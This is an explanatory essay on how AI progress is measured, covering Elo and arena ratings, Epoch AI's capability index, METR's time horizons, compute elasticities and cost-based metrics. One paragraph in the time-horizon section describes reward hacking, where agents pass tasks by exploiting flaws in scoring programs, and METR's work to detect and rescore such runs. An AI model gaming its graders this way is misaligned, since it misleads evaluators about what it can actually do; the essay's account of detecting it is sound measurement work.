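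Matches between old and new programs are a better test, because their results don't depend on where the rating scale's zero is set. In Pohl's tests, Stockfish 16, from June 2023, scored 36.9% over 3,000 games against Stockfish 19, from September 2026. Felten expected AlphaZero to score almost exactly that against perfect play, so a program released more than five years after the forecast could still be improved on by about that margin. The gap of 94 points amounts to roughly 30 points a year, which is slower than before but far from a plateau.

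Pohl's games start from openings chosen to reduce draws, which helps the better program show its advantage. Even so, 63.4% of the 27,000 games were drawn, and Black won only 40. The programs would probably be closer in rating if they played from the normal starting position. Felten predicted the end of progress too early, but ordinary chess may still be near its ceiling, with testers finding room for improvement by changing the starting positions. Benchmark designers do much the same when they replace a saturated test.

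### Ratings from human votes

Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena apply the same mathematics to chat models. A visitor enters a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits Bradley–Terry strengths to the votes and reports them on an Elo-like scale. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, with ties counted as half.

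Each equal increase in Elo rating multiplies a model's odds of being preferred by the same factor, but it needn't reflect the same gain in ability. Suppose two models answer 90% of requests equally well, and voters always prefer the first model on the other 10%, which are hard. The first model gets 55% of the votes and leads by only 35 points, even though it wins every hard request. If the share of hard requests doubles, its lead grows to 70 points without any change to either model. If such ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the odds of winning a vote follow a power law in compute for that mix of requests and voters.

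The margins of error on a leaderboard cover only sampling error. For two evenly matched models with no ties, the 95% interval for the gap between their ratings is about ±22 points after 1,000 direct votes and ±7 after 10,000. More votes don't correct for voters who reward a confident tone or an attractive layout, and they don't help when both answers are beyond the voters' ability to judge. In that case, votes move towards an even split and the ratings bunch together, as they do near perfect play in chess, although the models may be far from perfect. Rating models against test questions with known answers, instead of against each other, avoids that problem.

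## Capability indices: steady lines from a statistical model

Psychologists have long used item response theory to rate people by their answers to test questions. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes it as a family of mathematical models that link a trait that can't be observed directly, such as stress, to observable results. The method estimates people's abilities and the questions' difficulties together, rating a question as harder if able people fail it and a person as more able if they answer hard questions correctly. This reasoning is circular, but it gives definite answers if enough people have attempted the same questions.

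The Epoch Capabilities Index does the same for AI models, but treats each benchmark as one large question. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks, so the scale can continue after any one of them saturates. An early language model and a current one may have no informative test in common, because the early model fails every test that is hard for the current one. Models released between them took both old and new tests, and their results link the early model's scores to the current one's.

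Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind the index:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope *α* determines how fast scores rise as models improve, and it depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a test with 1,000 questions. If they are all about equally hard, the test detects small differences between models near that level but none elsewhere. A test with a wide spread of difficulty covers a wide range of models but measures each less precisely.

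Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, since most models were tested on only some of the benchmarks.

### From two scores to a capability gap

Solving the formula for capability gives

*C* − *D* = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ *α*

Suppose two models score 60% and 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 2. Their odds of a correct answer are 1.5 and 9, a ratio of 6. The natural logarithm of 6 is 1.79, and dividing by the slope gives a capability gap of 0.90 units. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, the same two scores would give a gap of 0.45.

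A third model another 0.90 units ahead would again have six times the odds, 54 to 1, which is a score of 98.2%. On the index, a gain of 8 percentage points near the top of this benchmark therefore equals a gain of 30 points lower down.

If every benchmark had the same slope, the index would be an Elo rating with benchmarks as the opponents, and a given gap would always correspond to the same ratio of odds. Because slopes differ, the ratio depends on the benchmark. A gap of 0.90 units multiplies the odds by 6 on the first benchmark and by 36 on the second.

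The index is at best an interval scale, because its zero and the size of its unit are conventions. The predicted scores stay the same if a constant is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes are halved. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues had those models at 1.81 and 2.65, so one of their units equals about 24 index points, and the gap in the example is about 21 index points.

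### The trend and the November 2026 records

Epoch AI estimated the rise of 14 points a year since September 2024 by fitting a straight line to the scores of 13 reasoning models, each of which led the index when it came out. The first was o1-mini, which scored 137, and the last was Claude Fable 5, which reached 162 in June 2026.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The previous best was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record the same month. However, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

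The line fitted to earlier models implied a score of about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. The record is therefore at the top of the range expected from steady progress. It may be the start of a faster trend, but one or two models are too few to show that, especially since each score near the frontier is uncertain by about three points either way.

Scores also change after release. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166, three points below its score in the November newsletter. Epoch AI refits the whole statistical model as results come in, which can change the scores even of AI models with no new results. Lee also gives separate scores by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 despite a lower overall score. Which of the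 two is more capable therefore depends partly on the mix of tests.

### What compute adds to the index

Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of training compute, although their capability estimates use no information about compute. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, each trained with a single recipe. Ten times the compute added 0.39 units on average, or about 9 index points, with 0.46 units for Llama 2 and 0.28 for Llama 3.1. Pooling all models with known compute gives 0.51 units, which is higher because newer models tend to use better methods as well as more compute.

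When scores on this scale rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the odds of a correct answer rise as a power of compute, as the odds of winning do with Elo ratings. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies these odds by about 2.2.

In Ho and colleagues' data, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. Fivefold yearly growth in compute accounts for about half of that rise with the average Llama slope, or about a third with the Llama 3.1 slope. Better methods account for the rest. Their central estimate is that methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, but the results from the three generations range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

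Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 show a similar disagreement. The largest Llama 2 model used about ten times the compute of the smallest and scored 15 points higher. The largest Llama 3.1 model used about fifty times the compute of the smallest but scored only 14 points higher. Some of the difference may be noise, since the small models' scores are uncertain by six points or more in each direction. The returns to compute may also have fallen between the two generations. Another possibility is that a point represents more capability at 120 than at 100. Benchmark data can't rule this out without an assumption about the shape of the curves.

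The straight line, which Fogelson and colleagues take as a sign that the right scale for capability is logarithmic in compute, is weaker evidence for that than it appears. Ho and colleagues chose the logistic function partly because earlier work had found that benchmark scores follow an S-curve as compute grows. If scores are a logistic function of log compute, inverting that function must give log compute. The line therefore supports the earlier finding about benchmark scores, and it would have bent if the researchers had assumed a different curve.

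### Where the intervals come from

The link function converts capability into a score, so it determines how much capability each gain in score represents. The table compares the logistic link with two others, counting a rise from 60% to 90% as one unit of capability in each case. The clipped linear link is a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The Gompertz link is the lopsided S-curve that the earlier token-by-token formula for accuracy produces.

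| Rise in score | Logistic | Clipped linear | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 60% to 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% to 98.2% | 1 | 0.27 | 1.11 |

If successive models scored 60%, 90% and 98.2% on one benchmark, their progress would be steady under the logistic link, slow sharply under the clipped linear link and accelerate slightly under the Gompertz link.

Ho and colleagues tested the clipped linear link on their data. It explained 86.8% of the variance in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic link. The two were about equally good at predicting scores left out of the fit, so there is little reason to prefer either based on these data.

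Using many benchmarks limits the problem, because a model near the ceiling of one test is usually in the middle of another, where the logistic and clipped linear links differ less. But this works only if all benchmarks have the same curve, shifted and stretched, and there is no obvious reason why a multiple-choice science exam and a set of programming jobs should share one.

Without that assumption, the curve shapes are free, and the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. Replacing each capability *C* in a fitted index with *f*(*C*), where *f* is any increasing function, keeps the order but can change the distances. Each benchmark's curve can then be redrawn so that the new capability gives the old score. Every prediction stays the same, so the new index fits exactly as well as the old one.

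Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but adds that other things people care about need not be linear in index points. Ho and colleagues' results offer a small test of the claim about impressiveness. They put the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0, yet many people found the second less impressive. The researchers suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, and that the early data are thin. Equal distances on the index may also not match people's sense of equal progress.

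The index holds up well to changes in the list of tests. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the model 100 times, yearly progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the fits. But all the fits used the logistic link, so they don't test the assumption that sets the intervals between scores.

### Benchmarks made for the current models

Designers replace saturated tests with ones that current models mostly fail, so the tests in the index depend on the models they measure. Epoch AI adds to this dependence by looking for benchmarks that are not yet saturated. It also looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable and widely used.

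If real progress slowed and designers responded with tests covering a narrower range of difficulty, so that small improvements still showed up, scores on each new test would climb as fast as before. The formula can correct for this by giving the new tests steeper slopes, but estimating those slopes requires models that also took other tests. If the estimated slopes are a quarter too low, every gain measured on those tests looks a third too large. Ho and colleagues penalise large parameter values in their fit, which could make the slopes too low. They also think the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet.

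A change in the subjects tested can have a similar effect. Suppose models improve every year by 10 points in coding and 2 points in writing. An index that weights the two equally rises by 6 points a year. If newer tests shift the weight to 90% coding, the index rises by 9.2 points a year, though neither skill is improving faster.

### Did progress accelerate in 2024?

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier of the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase fell just short of the twofold threshold they had set for an acceleration. On simulated data with no acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

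The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated date of the break they are usually thought to explain. Progress also seems to have sped up among the leading models without reasoning training. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, these models gained only 0.3 points from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3 Opus (February 2024), then 11 points over the next year, to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's score is uncertain by four or five points, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks.

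A change in the tests would make both kinds of model appear to improve faster, and the tests changed at about that time. Of the 39 benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' lists, 17 appeared by November 2023 and the other 22 in April 2024 or later. Many of the newer ones test mathematics, coding or multi-step tasks, the skills that reasoning training targets. If the fit has not fully corrected for this change, part of the apparent acceleration is due to the new tests.

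Epoch AI's main evidence that the acceleration is real comes from other measures. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four metrics and checked how well each curve predicted scores up to six months ahead. The metrics were the index itself, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks. On the first three, two separate lines described the scores best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves did almost as well, so the evidence for an acceleration is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate. The result also held when Epoch AI adjusted for how often companies release models, since frequent releases can look like fast progress.

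WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI points out that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could be hard to detect.

These cross-checks are less independent than they seem. The mathematics index avoids one weakness of the main index by using individual questions instead of whole benchmarks, but it still combines a test from 2021 with much harder ones from late 2024 onwards. METR's task collection also combines easier and harder sets. WeirdML, the only one of the four measures that relies on a single test, is also the only one without a break. This pattern would appear if changes in the tests caused the breaks, but Epoch AI's explanation fits it equally well.

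Ho and colleagues also checked whether companies had inflated the index by tuning models to particular tests. They compared capability estimates from benchmarks that leading developers report with estimates from benchmarks that they don't. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is somewhat reassuring about tuning, but it doesn't address how benchmark designers choose their questions.

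Progress in mathematics and programming probably did accelerate somewhat. Errors in the fitted slopes could explain the whole doubling only if the fit put the newer tests' slopes at about half their true values relative to the older ones. A smaller error could explain a good part of it. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to work whose results are hard to check automatically, because reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can mark the answers.

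## Time horizons: exponential growth and its relation to compute

METR's time horizon expresses an agent's ability as an amount of human working time, which is easy to picture, whereas a point on a capability index means little outside that index. By this measure, ability has grown exponentially since 2019, and since 2023 it has grown faster than training compute. Epoch AI's index has risen in roughly straight lines over the same years, so the two measures are consistent only if the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty.

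### From human timings to a horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task. For tasks without usable timings, METR relies on an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this applies to 29% of the 228 tasks METR used in early 2026.

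The agents generally get the same instructions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff connect a model to software tools, adjust the setup using a small, separate set of tasks, and then run the agent several times on every test task. A program marks each run as a pass or fail.

METR then fits a curve to each agent's results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the agent's chance of success is

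*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time. At *t* = *h* the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when *β* is 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons of 59 and 15 minutes fit a slope of 1 almost exactly. Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, had horizons of about 12 hours and 70 minutes, which implies a slope of only 0.6. At that slope, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by a third.

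An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The people in the comparison are closer to new hires than to people who already know the project. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

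### Doubling times and the choice of tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time-horizon metric in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026 METR released *Time Horizon 1.1*, which enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling times below come from that release.

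| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row changes little partly because METR didn't rerun the oldest models, so both columns use the original estimates for them. The shorter doubling times in the other rows come mainly from the change in tasks. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models hadn't changed. Estimated growth since 2023 went from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold per year. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and the trend depends on the tasks used as well as on the models.

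In April 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI put the frontier time horizon at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, as on a linear axis, the step from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 is about three times as large as all the earlier steps combined. Measured in doublings, as on a logarithmic axis, the four steps are about 3, 3.3, 2.2 and 2. The last two are therefore smaller than the first two, though the later models also came out in quicker succession.

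METR updated its measurements again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evaluations of public models. The new collection adds much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January release, had already estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

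The tasks used to measure these horizons mostly have answers that a program can check. METR also tested models on work that needs more judgement, and they did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

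### Why recent horizons are so uncertain

Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours has a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the interval is wide because the model had nearly saturated the tasks and because the human completion times for many of the long tasks were guessed rather than measured. Cotra, who works at METR, still took the result seriously. In January she had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had reached half of that.

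Estimating a 50% horizon requires tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it passes. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks, and no task was longer than 30 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

With so few long tasks, statistical details can noticeably affect the estimates. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made the curves too shallow and inflated recent 50% horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%. METR then tested how much its other choices affected the results.

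If METR changes Opus 4.6's results so that it passes every run of every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 9, even though the model has done strictly better. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole fitted curve. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length and 80% at a shorter one, so these failures raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% horizon. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks gave every model the same slope.

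A few tasks can have an even larger effect. About 15% of the collection is public, and leaving those tasks out lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from the five tasks that METR took from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the model also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so contamination may not be the explanation. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the horizon by only 5 to 10%.

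Human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest tend to be ones whose lengths METR has overestimated, so the noise probably inflates the horizons of the strongest agents. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring the effect and extrapolating back to zero noise. This correction lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by roughly 25 to 40% under the usual logistic model, but METR puts little trust in the exact figure.

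Time horizons are also harder to measure because an agent can sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses keywords and language models to search for suspicious runs, and several people then decide whether to rescore them. It also removed or rewrote tasks that made reward hacking too easy. When few long tasks distinguish the best models, rescoring a few runs can plausibly move a horizon by hours.

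Most of these problems affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Multiplying all task lengths by the same number shifts the trend line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

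An error in the recorded times that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR timed more skilled people on its harder tasks. If it did, the recorded times understate how long an ordinary professional would need on those tasks, and the gap widens as the tasks get harder. If true length rises as recorded length to the power 1.2, for example, a tenfold rise in the recorded horizon is about a 16-fold rise in the true one, and the elasticity of the horizon with respect to compute is 20% higher.

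### A model that ties horizon growth to compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, set out to predict what happens to horizons if compute stops growing so quickly. Their model starts with two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*b*) × *E*^*λ*

In the first equation, *Y* is the 50% horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the multiplier from better algorithms, so *AC* is effective compute. *F* can be any smooth function. The second equation describes research, where progress in algorithms depends on *E*, the compute spent on experiments. A positive *b* means that each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

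Dividing the second equation by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to *E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*b*. If experimental compute grows steadily, this rate becomes constant only when *A*^*b* grows as fast as *E*^*λ*. Algorithms then grow at *λ*/*b* times the growth rate of experimental compute.

From the first equation, the growth rate of the horizon is an elasticity, *e*, multiplied by the growth rates of training compute and algorithms added together. The last assumption is that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total research compute, so both grow at the same rate *g*. The result is

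growth of horizon = *e* × (1 + *λ*/*b*) × *g*

Between 2019 and 2025, both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates, so the elasticity *e* must also have been constant, which makes *F* a power law. If that law continues to hold, halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon.

The second equation leaves out researchers, which is the assumption most open to dispute. Whitfill and colleagues state that this rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems improve algorithms without more compute. Adding human staff to the equation changes the forecast little. With estimates for OpenAI, whose staff grew 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the number of AI systems doing research could grow much faster than human staff, so this check doesn't cover the feedback loop.

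The authors tested the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in compute but share nearly the same training method. They had to infer most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. Horizons for the Llama models were also measured directly on METR's tasks, though with less care than METR usually takes. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within the groups. The points levelled off at the top, perhaps because Meta trained all the Llama models on the same amount of text regardless of size. Adjusting for that with Hoffmann's formula raised the explained share to 95%.

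The estimated elasticity with algorithms held fixed is 0.454, so ten times the training compute lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute. Returns still diminish, but the exponent is much higher than the 0.154 that the step-error formula gives from Hoffmann's loss curve. Fivefold yearly growth in compute would by itself roughly double the horizon each year, and better methods would account for the rest of the trend. Whitfill and colleagues infer from that remainder that methods improved about 3.5-fold a year, with an interval from twofold to 37-fold.

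The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, models can complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach one-month tasks seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer for longer tasks and stricter reliability thresholds because more of the required progress falls in the period of slower compute growth. If the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data is real and the elasticity declines with scale, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

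So far the time horizon has grown faster than even the simple trend of doubling every seven months. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, that trend would reach a 40-hour work week in January 2028. If the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, models reached that level more than a year early, although METR changed the tasks in between.

This counts against a fixed ratio between the growth rates of compute and the horizon, though it doesn't refute the claim that a compute slowdown would slow the horizon's growth. The horizon's growth rate has risen from about threefold to about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI reports that training compute has grown fivefold a year over the whole period since 2020. The rapid expansion of reinforcement learning is one likely reason for the faster growth in the horizon. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027,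 once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of spending on compute. The tenfold rate in the November update suggests that the slowdown hadn't yet begun.

### An elasticity above or below 1

When two quantities both grow exponentially, one is a power of the other, and the exponent is the ratio of their logarithmic growth rates. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year, the elasticity of the horizon with respect to compute is ln 3.3 ÷ ln 4, or 0.86. Using the 6.9-fold annual growth since 2023 instead gives 1.4. Returns to compute are diminishing in the first case and increasing in the second.

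The table repeats the calculation with newer inputs. The last column also counts better methods, using Epoch AI's guess of a tenfold gain a year, so effective compute grows 50-fold.

| Doubling time of the horizon | Yearly growth | Compute grows 4-fold | Compute grows 5-fold | Effective compute grows 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 3.3-fold | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 6.9-fold | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.49 |
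| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 10-fold | 1.67 | 1.44 | 0.59 |
| 89 days (since 2024, January 2026 data) | 17-fold | 2.06 | 1.78 | 0.73 |

Returns to training compute alone go from diminishing to increasing as the starting year moves from 2019 to 2023, while returns to effective compute diminish in every row. The result for effective compute is uncertain, because the low end of Epoch AI's interval for improvement in methods is twofold a year. At that rate, the 3.6-month doubling time gives an elasticity of almost exactly 1. The 3.5-fold estimate from Whitfill and colleagues wouldn't be an independent check, since they derived it by assuming an elasticity of 0.454.

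Both ways of counting are valid. An investor who expects methods to keep improving for free might care about the training-compute columns, because they show how much the horizon has grown alongside each increase in training compute, the main thing that money buys. Someone asking what a larger training run would achieve with today's methods needs the elasticity at fixed algorithms. The best estimate of that here is 0.454, though it comes from two families of fairly old models.

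The table shows only correlation. By the same arithmetic, 3.3-fold growth in the horizon and 1.6-fold growth in OpenAI's staff give an elasticity of 2.5 with respect to headcount, but this doesn't show that doubling the staff would make the horizon nearly six times as long. Compute, staff, data and methods all grew together, and a ratio of two growth rates can't separate their effects.

### Does each doubling represent the same gain?

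Time horizons are measured in minutes, which have a true zero, so their elasticity with respect to compute is better defined than that of Elo ratings, whose zero is arbitrary. But the minutes measure how long people take to complete tasks, and equal increases in that time need not correspond to equal increases in a model's ability.

The time a person needs for a task might rise exponentially with its difficulty. For example, finding a fault might require choosing correctly between two options at each of several stages, with no feedback until the end. Each extra stage doubles the number of combinations, and so the search time. If agents learn to handle two more stages each year, their time horizon quadruples every year while their skill, measured in stages, grows at a constant rate.

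Other tasks take longer only because they have more steps of the same kind. A task that takes a person twice as long then has twice as many steps, and by the step-error formula an agent has to halve its error rate to keep the same chance of success. Exponential growth in the horizon then reflects an exponential fall in errors. METR describes its typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, which seems to involve both kinds of difficulty. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the curve in minutes whether the underlying ability is growing exponentially.

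Human time works as a scale only if it predicts which tasks are hard for agents. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at areas beyond software, such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different absolute horizons. On video understanding, though, human time correlated poorly with agents' success, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study that found the same for a broad range of paid work.

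On METR's software tasks, difficulty for AI agents is strongly related to how long the tasks take humans, but Nguyen and Fithian found that the relationship isn't a straight line. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a given agent. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks, estimating each task's difficulty from the agents' results, as in item response theory, and letting the curve linking difficulty to human time bend. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere.

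A 30-minute task in this collection is therefore not much harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart. The bent curve predicted held-out results better than the straight one on all twelve scores that Nguyen and Fithian calculated. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the bent curve changes the picture of GPT-4-era models more than that of recent ones.

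Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's straight-line fit seems to average over the flat stretch, so its published numbers may track general ability on the tasks better than they track human time. The steady doublings would then represent steady gains in the log-odds of success, as on Epoch AI's index, and the exponential growth in minutes would come from how human time maps onto difficulty.

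The same reasoning could explain the apparent acceleration in 2024. METR's collection combines different sets of tasks, including 66 very short ones that METR timed differently from the rest. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year, and each doubling of human time adds half a unit of difficulty among the short tasks but a quarter of a unit among the longer ones. The horizon then doubles every six months while models work through the short tasks and every three months once they reach the longer ones. The chart bends upwards at that point even though the models improve at a constant rate.

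Such an effect could have contributed, since the frontier moved from a few minutes to about an hour between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. But it probably isn't the whole explanation, because the horizon grew about twelvefold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, all of it above the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian's curve is close to straight there, so this growth isn't just a jump across tasks of equal difficulty. However, the top of that range depends heavily on expert guesses about how long people would take. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the same relationship may not hold beyond 30 hours, where a new set of tasks could make the next doubling much easier or much harder than the last.

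## Cost and economic value

A time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, but not what the agent's attempt costs. An agent that finishes a two-hour job for $5 gets the same credit as one that finishes it for $500. Spending can also change the result, because an agent with a larger budget can run more experiments or try again. Cost-based measures therefore plot a model's score as a curve that rises with spending.

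### Four ways to read a spending curve

METR's note on capability metrics describes several ways to reduce a curve of score against spending to one number. Most benchmarks report the score at a fixed level of spending. Another method fixes a score and measures the spending each model needs to reach it. This works well for tracking how fast an existing ability gets cheaper, but it produces no number for a model that never reaches the target.

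Two other measures compare the model with a person doing the same work. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the model does at least as well as a person given the same money. It exists only if people eventually overtake the model as budgets grow, which METR thinks is true of most tasks today. The saving relative to a human is the largest difference, across all levels of spending, between what a person would charge to produce the same result and what the model cost.

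These measures can rank the same two models differently. Suppose a person improves a program by one point for every $1,000 spent. For *x* dollars, model A improves it by 2 × (*x*/100)^0.25 points and model B by (*x*/100)^0.5 points.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for $100 | 2.0 | 1.0 | A |
| Score for $10,000 | 6.3 | 10.0 | B |
| Cost of 3 points | $506 | $900 | A |
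| Cost of 5 points | $3,906 | $2,500 | B |
| Expenditure horizon | $5,429 | $10,000 | B |
| Saving relative to a human | $2,565 | $2,500 | A |

Model B's expenditure horizon is nearly twice as long, yet model A saves slightly more money. A sensible buyer would stop paying for model A at $855, because each dollar after that buys more from a person. By then, model A has produced 3.4 points, for which a person would charge $3,420. The expenditure horizon also counts spending after this point, while the model is still ahead of a person overall but its lead is shrinking.

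The problem does not arise if one model is better at every budget. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. On those two results, Astra scored higher in less time.

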